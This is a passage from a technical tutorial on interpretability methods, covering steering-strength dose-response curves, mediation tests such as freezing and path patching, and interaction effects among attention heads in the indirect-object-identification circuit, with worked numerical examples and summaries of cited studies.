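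*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, ICML 2026) derives several of these shapes mathematically for a model far simpler than a transformer. The paper divides the vocabulary into equal, non-overlapping groups, one for each concept, and each context contains words from only one group. A word is more likely when the context comes from its own group, and nothing else about the context affects its probability. The model has no layers. It assigns each context a vector and converts that vector linearly into logits. The paper also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly. The steering vector is computed in the usual way, as the average vector for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

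For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. Adding α times the steering vector then changes the token's original probability p₀(z) to

p(z) = p₀(z)e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Every logit changes linearly with α, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token's probability rises only while its M is above the probability-weighted average of M. As α grows, probability shifts to tokens with high M, which raises that average. Most tokens eventually fall below it, so their probability rises to a single peak and then declines. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, and those with the lowest M lose it throughout.

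For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three words: "ecstatic" with M = 2, "happy" with M = 1 and "table" with M = 0.

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The same intervention produces a differently shaped curve for each outcome. The probability of "happy" rises to a peak at α ≈ 1.4 and then falls, while the total probability of the two joy words keeps rising along an S-curve. The logit difference between "ecstatic" and "happy" rises in a straight line, by exactly 1 at each step.

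Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always increases with α and write it as a tanh, the standard S-shaped function, of a quantity ν(α) plus a constant. Any probability can be written as a tanh of its own log-odds, so the curve looks like a standard S only if ν(α) is nearly straight. In the example above, the log-odds of a joy word rise by 1.36, 1.60 and 1.80 over the first three steps, which is close enough to a straight line.

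They also examine cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small doses, its increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of M among the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the cost to a quarter, whereas it cuts the gain in the target concept's probability only to about half. The result concerns average performance on the training data, so it's compatible with steering that improves accuracy on one particular task.

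The last result applies to real transformers because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. At very large doses, the added vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, so only its direction remains after rescaling. The logits then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. A plateau at extreme doses is therefore caused by normalisation and isn't evidence about a circuit.

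Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. They tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and flat at large doses, as predicted.

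The S-curve prediction was less reliable, and they call it "more often true than false" across the full set of results. At each dose they sampled 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts, and another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present. Curves were less clean for harder concepts such as lying and for vectors added in early layers. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and stricter instructions to the judge removed much of it. The original instructions also accepted any related word even if the sentence made no sense, so text in these experiments could score highly without being coherent.

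### Midpoint, potency and efficacy

Researchers can summarise an S-curve by fitting a four-parameter logistic function, which pharmacologists use for drug responses. For a dose d above zero,

R(d) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (EC50/d)^s)

R₀ is the response without the intervention, R_max is the upper plateau and s is the steepness. EC50 is the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. For paired prompts, k, the fraction of the way to the counterfactual, is a suitable dose because it starts at 0, unlike λ.

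Potency is how small a dose is needed, so a lower EC50 means higher potency. Efficacy is how large the effect can get, so a larger gap between R₀ and R_max means higher efficacy. An effect measured at a single dose depends on both potency and efficacy. Suppose a vector has an EC50 of 8 and a maximum effect of 1 in setting A, and an EC50 of 4 and a maximum effect of 0.8 in setting B, with s = 2 in both.

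| Dose | Effect in A | Effect in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

An experimenter who tested only a dose of 4 would conclude that the vector works twice as well in B, and one who tested only 32 would conclude that it works worse there. Comparing two heads by full ablation has the same problem. The head with the larger effect may have the higher efficacy, or it may have received a dose further along its curve.

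*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used an automated research system to run the experiments, and it needs replication. Pinto added vectors that either induce or bypass refusal, first in single-turn chat and then in an agent setting where the model uses simulated tools over several turns. He fitted logistic curves to eight combinations of model and vector. In all five combinations eligible for his comparison of effect ratios, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal-inducing vector, the ratio fell from 10.05 to 0.84.

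The fitted upper plateaus in the two settings differed by at most 0.012 in these five cases, so different ceilings can't account for much of the crossing. The midpoints differed more. For the same Qwen vector, the midpoint was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting, so the agent needed a smaller dose. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. But at one dose for each model, the effect ratios were almost the same, at 1.04 and 1.00. Llama is the only eligible case in which the midpoint increased, and the result is fragile. When Pinto excluded doses above his validity limit, the estimated increase was 1.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero.

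One apparent shift was an artefact of the curve fitting. For OLMo-2-7B with the refusal-inducing vector, the fitted midpoint was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent setting, which would have been the largest increase in the study, ignoring differences in the models' dose units. But the agent response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and then dropped to about zero at 43, as the share of coherent outputs fell from 23% to 1%. The procedure fitted a descending S-curve to that drop and put the midpoint between the last two doses. Only two of the 200 agent outputs at the top dose were coherent, and because the software couldn't estimate their variability, it gave that point the same weight as a very precise one. When the midpoint was instead taken as the dose at which the observed response first crossed one half, the shift was −3.6 rather than +20.4. Pinto excluded the case from his conclusions.

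### Testing a shape

Leaving some doses out of the fit matters even more for a logistic curve than for a line, because a logistic curve has four parameters and a sweep may have only five or six points. The held-out doses can also help distinguish between competing accounts, and are most useful where the accounts' predictions differ most. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 at λ = +1, 0 and −1. A line predicts 2.0 at −½. If the response instead jumps somewhere between 0 and −1, the value at −½ will be close to 2.5 or 1.5.

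Ahmad and colleagues' fitted lines predicted responses at the two half-step doses with a median error of 9% of each component's response range. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at those doses, depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by less than their standard error. These results are evidence against a sharp switch within the tested range, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also have predicted the responses at the new doses.

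The rival curve should represent a different explanation and, where possible, have the same number of parameters. Pinto tested whether moving from chat to the agent setting shifts the curve along the dose axis or stretches it vertically. The horizontal shift fitted better in all five eligible cases, and in four of the five once he removed the doses above his limit. He also tried four other S-shaped functions in place of the logistic. The logistic fitted best in only one case, and the size of the estimated shift varied by up to a factor of three across the functions, though its direction never changed. When data can't distinguish between S-shaped functions, they can still support a claim about the direction of a shift, but not a precise estimate of the midpoint.

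Averages need checking against individual prompts because the average curve can have a different shape from the individual ones. If a model switches from one answer to another at a dose of 1 on the first prompt, 2 on the second, and so on up to 10 on the tenth, the share of prompts that have switched rises in equal steps. This looks like a proportional response, although every prompt has a threshold. If most of the thresholds lie near the middle of the range, the average is an S-curve whose steepness reflects how much the thresholds vary between prompts, not how abruptly the model responds to any one prompt.

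An average can also hide opposite responses. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering raised the average logit for the intended behaviour for all seven methods of constructing the vector, but 29% to 43% of the test examples moved the other way. On individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) had earlier reported the same effect. On the six datasets hardest to steer, about half of the examples moved the wrong way and some of the averages were negative. A nearly flat average can therefore come from a component with large effects of opposite sign on different prompts. Reporting the share of prompts that move in each direction and the spread of their midpoints distinguishes such a component from one that has no effect.

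## How do you test whether one component acts through another?

A dose-response curve shows how an effect grows with the strength of an intervention, but it is only weak evidence about the route the effect takes. A mediator is a component that carries an upstream change towards the output. If the name movers mediate the effect of S-inhibition head 8.6, most of that effect should disappear when an experimenter stops them from responding to the head. If the head acts directly on the output, blocking their response should make little difference.

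### From medicine to language models

The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from epidemiology. A drug might prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland showed how to define the direct and indirect parts of such an effect without assuming that they simply add together, and in 2001 Judea Pearl gave definitions for causal models in general. Both accounts rely on a case that nobody can observe, in which a patient takes the drug but her blood pressure stays where it would have been without it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) describes the resulting methods as tools for estimating effects from observational data under strict assumptions. In a neural network, an experimenter can create the equivalent of the unobservable case by overwriting an activation.

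Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. The change in the prompt was the cause, and individual neurons and attention heads were the possible mediators. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used the same design on sums. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, two questions that differed only in their numbers. They patched a component's activation from the first question into the run on the second and measured how far the model's probabilities moved towards the first answer. Their formula for the indirect effect is

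IE = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

where r is the answer to the first question, r′ is the answer to the second, and P and P\* are the probabilities without and with the patch. If the patch raises the probability of r from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of r′ from 0.50 to 0.25, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the indirect effect is 1.5. This is useful for ranking components, but it isn't a share of the whole effect and has no upper limit.

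Stolfo and colleagues also compared different pairs of questions to work out what information each component carries. When the two questions had different answers, the MLP layers around layer 20 had large effects at the last token. When the questions had different numbers but the same answer (25 + 7 and 14 + 18), those effects fell sharply, while the effects of the most influential attention layers stayed roughly the same. They concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token and the MLP layers then produce the result.

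That is a claim about order, but these measurements only relate each component to the prompt. They would look much the same if the MLP layers got their information from somewhere other than those attention layers. To test the link between two components, the experimenter has to change the upstream component instead of the prompt.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let u be the activation of the upstream component and d the activation of the downstream one. Y(u, d) is the outcome, usually the logit difference, when the two have those values and the rest of the model responds normally. The clean values are u₁ and d₁. The experimenter changes the upstream component from u₁ to u₀, and d₀ is the value the downstream component then takes without being set directly. Combining the two values of each component gives four possible runs.

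Suppose that y = 1.5d + 0.5u, that d always equals u, and that the experimenter changes u from 1 to 0.

| Run | Upstream | Downstream | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | u₁ = 1 | d₁ = 1 | 2.0 |
| Upstream changed, downstream free to respond | u₀ = 0 | d₀ = 0 | 0 |
| Upstream changed, downstream frozen | u₀ = 0 | d₁ = 1 | 1.5 |
| Downstream changed alone | u₁ = 1 | d₀ = 0 | 0.5 |

The total effect and the two indirect effects are differences between these runs:

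TE = Y(u₁, d₁) − Y(u₀, d₀)

NIE = Y(u₁, d₁) − Y(u₁, d₀)

PIE = Y(u₀, d₁) − Y(u₀, d₀)

TE is the loss when the upstream change can act along every route, and it equals 2 in the example. NIE is the loss when only the downstream component changes, and PIE is the gain from restoring that component's clean value after the upstream change. Both equal 1.5 in the example. They are the same noising and denoising effects as before, except that the upstream change replaces the counterfactual prompt.

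The direct effect is what the upstream change does without the mediator's help. With the mediator held at d₀, it is

PDE = Y(u₁, d₀) − Y(u₀, d₀)

which is 0.5 in the example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the total effect divides into three parts,

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

where INT, the interaction, is NIE − PIE. The example gives 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. There is a second direct effect, measured with the mediator held at its clean value d₁, and it equals PDE + INT.

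Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl's version starts from a baseline run and changes only the mediator. If the baseline is the run with the upstream change, his natural indirect effect is PIE, the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the abbreviation NIE for the noising effect, which starts from the clean run. The two are equal only when INT is zero. The confusion arises partly because experiments on networks often have no obvious baseline. For example, both of Stolfo and colleagues' arithmetic questions are ordinary, so either could count as the clean one. A paper that reports an indirect effect should therefore give the formula or identify the starting run.

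### The test in steps

For head 8.6 and name mover 9.9, a full test has five steps.

1. **Change the upstream component and see whether the mediator moves.** Give 8.6 its value from a counterfactual prompt, let the run continue, and record what 9.9 attends to and what it writes. If 9.9 doesn't change at all, it can't be carrying the effect.
2. **Repeat the change with the mediator frozen.** Hold 9.9 at its clean value while 8.6 changes. Whatever part of the loss disappears must have depended on 9.9's response.
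3. **Change only the mediator.** In an otherwise clean run, give 9.9 the value it took when 8.6 changed. If 8.6 acts through 9.9, this should reproduce much of the loss.
4. **Restore the mediator after the upstream change.** Put 9.9's clean value back into the run with the altered 8.6 and see how much of the logit difference returns.
5. **Freeze control components.** Repeat the freezing test with heads from the same layers that have no proposed role in the circuit.

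When the experimenter changes only the mediator, the replacement value matters. Zeroing 9.9, or giving it its value from the counterfactual prompt, would also remove information that never came from 8.6, so the result would measure the importance of 9.9 in general.

Restoring a whole component needs no extra run after freezing it, because in a single pass through the network, both mean changing 8.6 while holding 9.9 at its clean value. The experimenter compares the outcome with the clean run to find how much is still missing (0.5 in the example above), and with the fully changed run to find how much has come back (1.5). Restoring becomes a separate experiment when the experimenter restores only part of the mediator. The IOI claim is about where 9.9 attends, so restoring its attention pattern without restoring the information it copies tests that claim more closely than restoring its whole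 output.

Controls are necessary because freezing a head also stops it from responding to the upstream change in any other way. Freezing a head can therefore alter the result even if the head is not part of the proposed route.

A low result for head 9.9 wouldn't rule out the name movers as a group, since heads 9.6 and 10.0 could still respond. The experimenter can freeze all three together, but their separate shares may not add up to the joint share. For several mediators, Rountree and colleagues write the total effect as the sum of the direct effect, an indirect effect for each mediator, and a leftover interaction term.

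The result also applies only to the dose tested. If 9.9's attention follows an S-curve, it may carry most of the effect of a moderate change in 8.6 but a smaller share of an extreme one, because the attention can't move any further. Repeating the freezing test at several doses would show whether the share changes.

### Freezing and changing the mediator can give different shares

The usual summary of a freezing test is the mediated fraction, the share of the upstream effect that disappears when the mediator is frozen:

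mediated fraction = 1 − [Y(u₁, d₁) − Y(u₀, d₁)] / TE

The fraction on the right is the remaining loss divided by the total loss. Putting both terms over TE and cancelling Y(u₁, d₁) leaves

mediated fraction = [Y(u₀, d₁) − Y(u₀, d₀)] / TE = PIE / TE

Changing only the mediator gives NIE / TE instead, so the two shares differ by INT / TE. In the example, both shares are 1.5 / 2, or 75%, because the outcome is the sum of the two routes' effects.

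Suppose instead that y = 0.5u + 0.5d + ud, again with d = u. The clean outcome is still 2 and the fully changed outcome is still 0. With u changed and d frozen at 1, y is 0.5, so freezing d preserves only 0.5 of the 2 and the mediated fraction is 25%. Changing d alone also gives y = 0.5, which is a loss of 1.5, or 75% of the total effect. INT is 1, half of the total effect. Both shares are correct, because the product ud needs both components. Removing either one destroys it, and restoring d alone can't bring it back. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests could report the mediator as minor or dominant, depending on which test it was. The interaction can be this large in practice. With the whole prompt as the upstream change, the noising and denoising effects of 9.9 (0.29 and 2.58) imply an INT of −2.29.

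The mediated fraction can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 without any interaction. If y = 1.5d − 0.5u, the total effect is 1 and PIE is 1.5, so the mediated fraction is 150%. Blocking the mediator leaves only the opposing direct effect of −0.5. If y = d − u, the two routes cancel exactly, so the total effect is zero and the fraction is undefined, even though the effect through d is 1. Such cancellation is a realistic possibility in the IOI circuit, which contains heads that write against the right answer. Reporting the effects in logits alongside the fraction helps prevent misreading these cases, as well as cases where the fraction swings widely because the total effect is small.

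### Path patching

Freezing 9.9 blocks everything that reaches the output through 9.9, including influence that went from 8.6 to some other component first. Path patching tests a single connection. The experimenter computes the receiving component's input as if the sender had changed, while every other component reads the clean stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, this takes only one subtraction and one addition:

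receiver's input = clean stream − sender's clean output + sender's changed output

The receiver then computes a new output, which the experimenter passes on to the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues used this method, path patching, to trace the IOI circuit. The experimenter can narrow the test further by altering only the receiver's queries, keys or values. The claimed connection from head 8.6 to head 9.9 runs into 9.9's queries.

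Path patching starts with everything clean except the receiver's input, so the share it measures is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect (NIE / TE). A small share is evidence against a strong direct connection, but the sender may still influence the receiver through components in between.

### Four heads that were not the relay

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used path patching and freezing to look for a mediator and found none. The model, AION-1, is a transformer trained on astronomical data, whose encoder has twelve blocks of twelve heads each. A small trained network uses the encoder's output to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance. The outcome measure is R², the share of the variation in true redshifts that the estimates explain. It is 0.869 when the model gets only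 brightness measurements and 0.931 when it also gets an image.

Most of that improvement depends on one head in the first block, Head 3. Zeroing it lowers R² by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head in the block. Among the fifth of galaxies most obscured by dust, the drop is 0.108. To test whether Head 3 acts through particular later heads, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of all 144 heads, then zeroed the five most promising ones outside the first block. They confirmed four that passed their threshold on the dusty galaxies. Individually, these heads had small effects, at most 0.005 in R² over all galaxies.

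Path patching removed Head 3's output from the input to one later head at a time. The resulting change in the later head's output was 79% to 105% of that output's normal size for the four confirmed heads and 49% to 79% for eight control heads, so all twelve would have passed a test that checked only whether the mediator's output changed. But cutting the strongest connection reproduced only 7.1% of Head 3's effect on R². The next two reproduced 4.7% and 4.0%, and no control exceeded 0.16%.

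Cutting one connection at a time can miss an effect that several heads carry together, so Zhang and colleagues also zeroed Head 3 while freezing all four confirmed heads at their clean outputs. On the dusty galaxies, the mediated fraction was 0.030 (interval −0.006 to 0.064), meaning that freezing the four heads prevented about 0.003 of the 0.108 loss. Freezing four control heads from the same blocks gave −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032), meaning that zeroing Head 3 did slightly more harm when the control heads couldn't respond. Freezing therefore had a side effect about as large as the effect under study. With the control value as the baseline, the confirmed heads' share rises to about 7%, which is still small.

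R² makes these percentages harder to interpret because it depends on squared errors. Suppose that zeroing Head 3 shifts each estimate by an amount unrelated to the model's existing errors. If one connection caused a quarter of every shift, cutting it alone would reproduce only a sixteenth of the loss in R², but freezing that prevented a quarter of every shift would remove 44% of the loss. The path patching figures may therefore understate what single connections carry. The freezing result is the stronger evidence against a large relay through these four heads, because freezing would tend to overstate the relay's size.

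This result is evidence about those four heads only. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect could run through the MLP layers, through many weak connections together, or straight along the residual stream to the network that makes the estimate. The gradient screen may also have missed a head whose importance appears only after Head 3 has changed. Freezing all the later attention heads together, and then all the later MLP layers as well, would help narrow this down. Any loss that remained with both frozen would have to come from the direct route.

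### A dependence without a direct connection

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a head that clearly depends on an earlier layer and found that the direct connection carries almost none of that dependence. They used the IOI task in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each, they chose the head whose replacement by its average output lowered the logit difference most, by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and lower that name's logit.

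The upstream component was the first MLP layer. Dahiya and Blondin ran the models on a matched sentence in which a different name replaced the second "John", so that no name repeated. They then ran the models on the original sentence, but replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output from the matched sentence. The suppressing head's attention to the second "John" fell in all three models. To isolate the direct connection, they added only the difference between the MLP layer's two outputs to the suppressing head's input.

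| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Direct share of the attention effect | Direct share of the logit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.0 | 0.060% |
| 410M | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.0 | −0.013% |
| 1B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.0 | 0.009% |

They conclude that the influence reaches the head through components in between, but they don't identify those components. Some attention remains after the replacement, so the head doesn't depend on the first MLP layer alone.

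The zero direct shares may be less informative than they look. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the attention heads and the MLP in each Pythia layer read the same input in parallel. The first MLP layer therefore sees only the token at its own position, and its output differs between the two sentences only at the second name. The suppressing head computes its queries at the last token, which is the same in both sentences. Dahiya and Blondin describe the problem in terms of the head's query input. If they added the difference only to that input, they added nothing, and the direct share had to be zero. Only the connection into the keys, which the head computes at the second name, could have carried an effect.

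However, the same property of Pythia supports their broader conclusion. A layer that processes each token separately can't detect that a name has repeated. It can only pass on information about the name for later attention heads to compare. Before path patching a connection, it is worth checking that the sender's output differs between the two runs at the positions the receiver reads.

### When the mediated fraction has to be 1

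The opposite problem arises when the design guarantees full mediation. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, ran a freezing test on variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. They changed one group of input features, such as the financial columns in a census record, and measured how far the compressed version moved. They repeated the change with one layer of the encoder frozen at its clean activations and calculated

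MR = (TE − RE) / TE

where RE is the effect that remains. This is the mediated fraction with the input as the upstream change and a whole layer as the mediator. They clamped each ratio to the range from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of raw ratios that had fallen outside it. They call this share the nonlinear interaction strength, on the grounds that a linear model would keep every ratio inside the range.

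Across 75 trained models, no ratio fell outside the range, and the ratios were close to 1 for every layer and every group of features. Roy and colleagues correctly attribute this to the architecture of their encoders, which is a single chain of layers with no path around any of them. Freezing any layer therefore blocks the change, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish one layer from another.

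They also take the absence of ratios outside the range as a sign that the encoders behave almost linearly, but this doesn't follow. In a chain, freezing a whole layer reduces the remaining effect to zero however nonlinear the layers are. In a network with parallel routes, even a perfectly linear model can produce a ratio outside the range. For example, if y = d − 2u and d = u, changing u from 1 to 0 moves y by 1. With d frozen, the same change moves y by 2. Roy and colleagues measure effects as distances, which are never negative, so the ratio is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

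Values outside the range are still worth reporting because they can reveal opposing routes, interactions or side effects of freezing. Clamping values to the range would have changed Zhang and colleagues' control result from −0.041 to 0, hiding the disturbance that the controls were meant to detect.

The same result is guaranteed in a transformer if an experimenter freezes the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position. No earlier change can then affect the output, so the mediated fraction is 1 for any upstream component. Freezing only the output of a head or an MLP layer leaves other paths through the residual stream open, so the mediated fraction can be less than 1.

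## When do components have to be tested as a group?

The mediation tests follow an effect from one component to another, but a circuit usually has many components. Testing them one at a time gives their joint effect only if it is the sum of their separate effects. If one component's effect depends on what the others are doing, its effect measured alone can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign. The interaction (INT) measures this dependence, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what controls its size.

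### Why a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Information in a transformer can reach the output without passing through any one component. When an experimenter patches head 9.9, the residual stream still carries the outputs of earlier layers past it, and the other eleven heads in layer 9 still add their own outputs. Everything that reaches later layers without passing through a component is called its bypass. In a noising run, the later layers therefore receive a counterfactual output from 9.9 mixed with a clean bypass, while in a denoising run they receive a clean output mixed with a counterfactual bypass.

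Take the change of prompt as the upstream change. Let z′ be the residual stream just after the component in the counterfactual run. Switching to the clean prompt changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Let Ψ be the function by which all the later layers turn the stream into a logit difference. The two effects are then

NIE = Ψ(z′ + δ_B + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B)

PIE = Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′)

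The noising effect is the effect of δ_M when the bypass is clean, and the denoising effect is its effect when the bypass is counterfactual. INT is the difference between the two, so NIE = PIE + INT.

If Ψ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, then δ_M has the same effect from either starting point and INT is zero. INT is also zero if the component and its bypass have separate effects that simply add, even if each effect is curved, or if the change of prompt leaves one of them untouched. Otherwise INT depends on the curvature of Ψ. Suppose that the stream is a single number, Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 3. The noising effect is 16 − 9 = 7 and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, so INT is 6. This equals 1 × 2 × 3, the two changes multiplied by the second derivative of z². The general result has the same form:

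INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the greatest curvature of Ψ between the four runs)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. Attention, neurons and the rescaling steps all make Ψ curved, so INT is rarely exactly zero in a trained transformer.

An extreme case is y = 2·max(u, d) with d = u, where both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Noising d alone leaves u at 1, so y stays at 2 and the noising effect is 0. Denoising d alone raises y from 0 to 2, so the denoising effect is 2 and INT is −2. Judging by noising alone, d seems irrelevant, but judging by denoising alone, it seems to account for the whole change in y. This is an OR structure, because either input is enough to bring y to 2. An AND structure, such as y = 2·min(u, d), needs both inputs, so noising d lowers y from 2 to 0, denoising d leaves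 y at 0, and INT is +2.

### How large the interaction is in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect in several models. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the partner prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the partner had three unrelated names. The two rankings agreed less in larger models. The correlation for IOI with three-name partners fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

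These correlations cover every head, including the many with almost no effect, whose order may be close to arbitrary. A correlation of 0.15 therefore doesn't show how much the two methods differ on the most important heads; that has to be checked head by head.

INT depends on the size of the patch, as the formula predicts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six IOI heads with different roles and moved each head's output gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value. INT grew in magnitude roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Only δ_M varies in this experiment, so the linear growth suggests that the average curvature changes little along the way. If the clean and counterfactual prompts were twice as similar, δ_M and δ_B would both halve, and INT would fall to about a quarter.

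Similar prompts therefore keep INT small, but they can also hide part of the circuit. The induction heads contribute almost entirely through INT, so they drop out of the top 26 when the partner prompt only swaps the names.

Models built to have known circuits can also be misleading, because a method that ignores interactions can pass tests on them and still fail on a trained model. Researchers check circuit-discovery methods on models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects are additive. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input.

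### Both rankings misplace parts of the IOI circuit

The table gives the two effects for some of the IOI heads, averaged over 1,000 pairs with three-name partners. Ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
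| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Ranking heads by noising alone puts head 9.6, a name mover, third from the bottom, because giving it its counterfactual value in a clean run slightly improves the answer. Denoising alone underrates the heads that prepare the signal for the name movers, because restoring a previous token or induction head does nothing in a sentence without a repeated name. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by denoising effect.

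Removing INT from the noising effect therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it misses a different set of heads. Running both experiments and keeping the heads that score highly on either would recover all the heads in this table except 10.7, which stands out at the negative end of both rankings. A large INT is also a reason to test a head together with others. But these are averages, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's role on a particular sentence may differ from its average role.

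### From single effects to a group effect

For two components A and B, the joint effect of giving both their counterfactual values in a clean run is

NIE(A and B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction. It equals the change in A's noising effect once B has already been ablated, and also the change in B's once A has been ablated. If A costs 1 alone, B costs 1 alone, and the two together cost 3, the cross-interaction is +1.

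A group of three components has three single effects, three pairwise cross-interactions, and a three-way term for the rest of the joint effect. In general, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure individually. But ablating the whole group in one run and subtracting the single effects gives the total of all the cross-interactions.

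Cross-interaction and INT have opposite signs in simple cases. We treat u and d as two components that can be set separately, both starting at 1.

| Outcome | Loss from u alone | Loss from d alone | Loss from both | Cross-interaction | INT of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2·max(u, d), an OR | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| 2·min(u, d), an AND | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | +2 |

The signs differ because INT is the effect of d with u intact minus its effect with u changed, while the cross-interaction is subtracted in the other order. With more than two components, they also differ in scope, since INT compares a component with everything in its bypass at once and the cross-interaction is specific to one partner. A head can therefore have a large INT without interacting with the head an experimenter has in mind.

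For the IOI circuit, ablating two groups of heads together can have a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Using three-name partners, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads together, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, and the same was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 equals the 3.68 measured, apart from rounding.

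Ablating the same 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. The heads therefore help the behaviour only while the circuit is working, and harm it otherwise. The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit and records how much of the behaviour survives. Because the circuit is present throughout, this test can't measure what the outside heads do after the circuit fails.

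### AND structures, OR structures and backup heads

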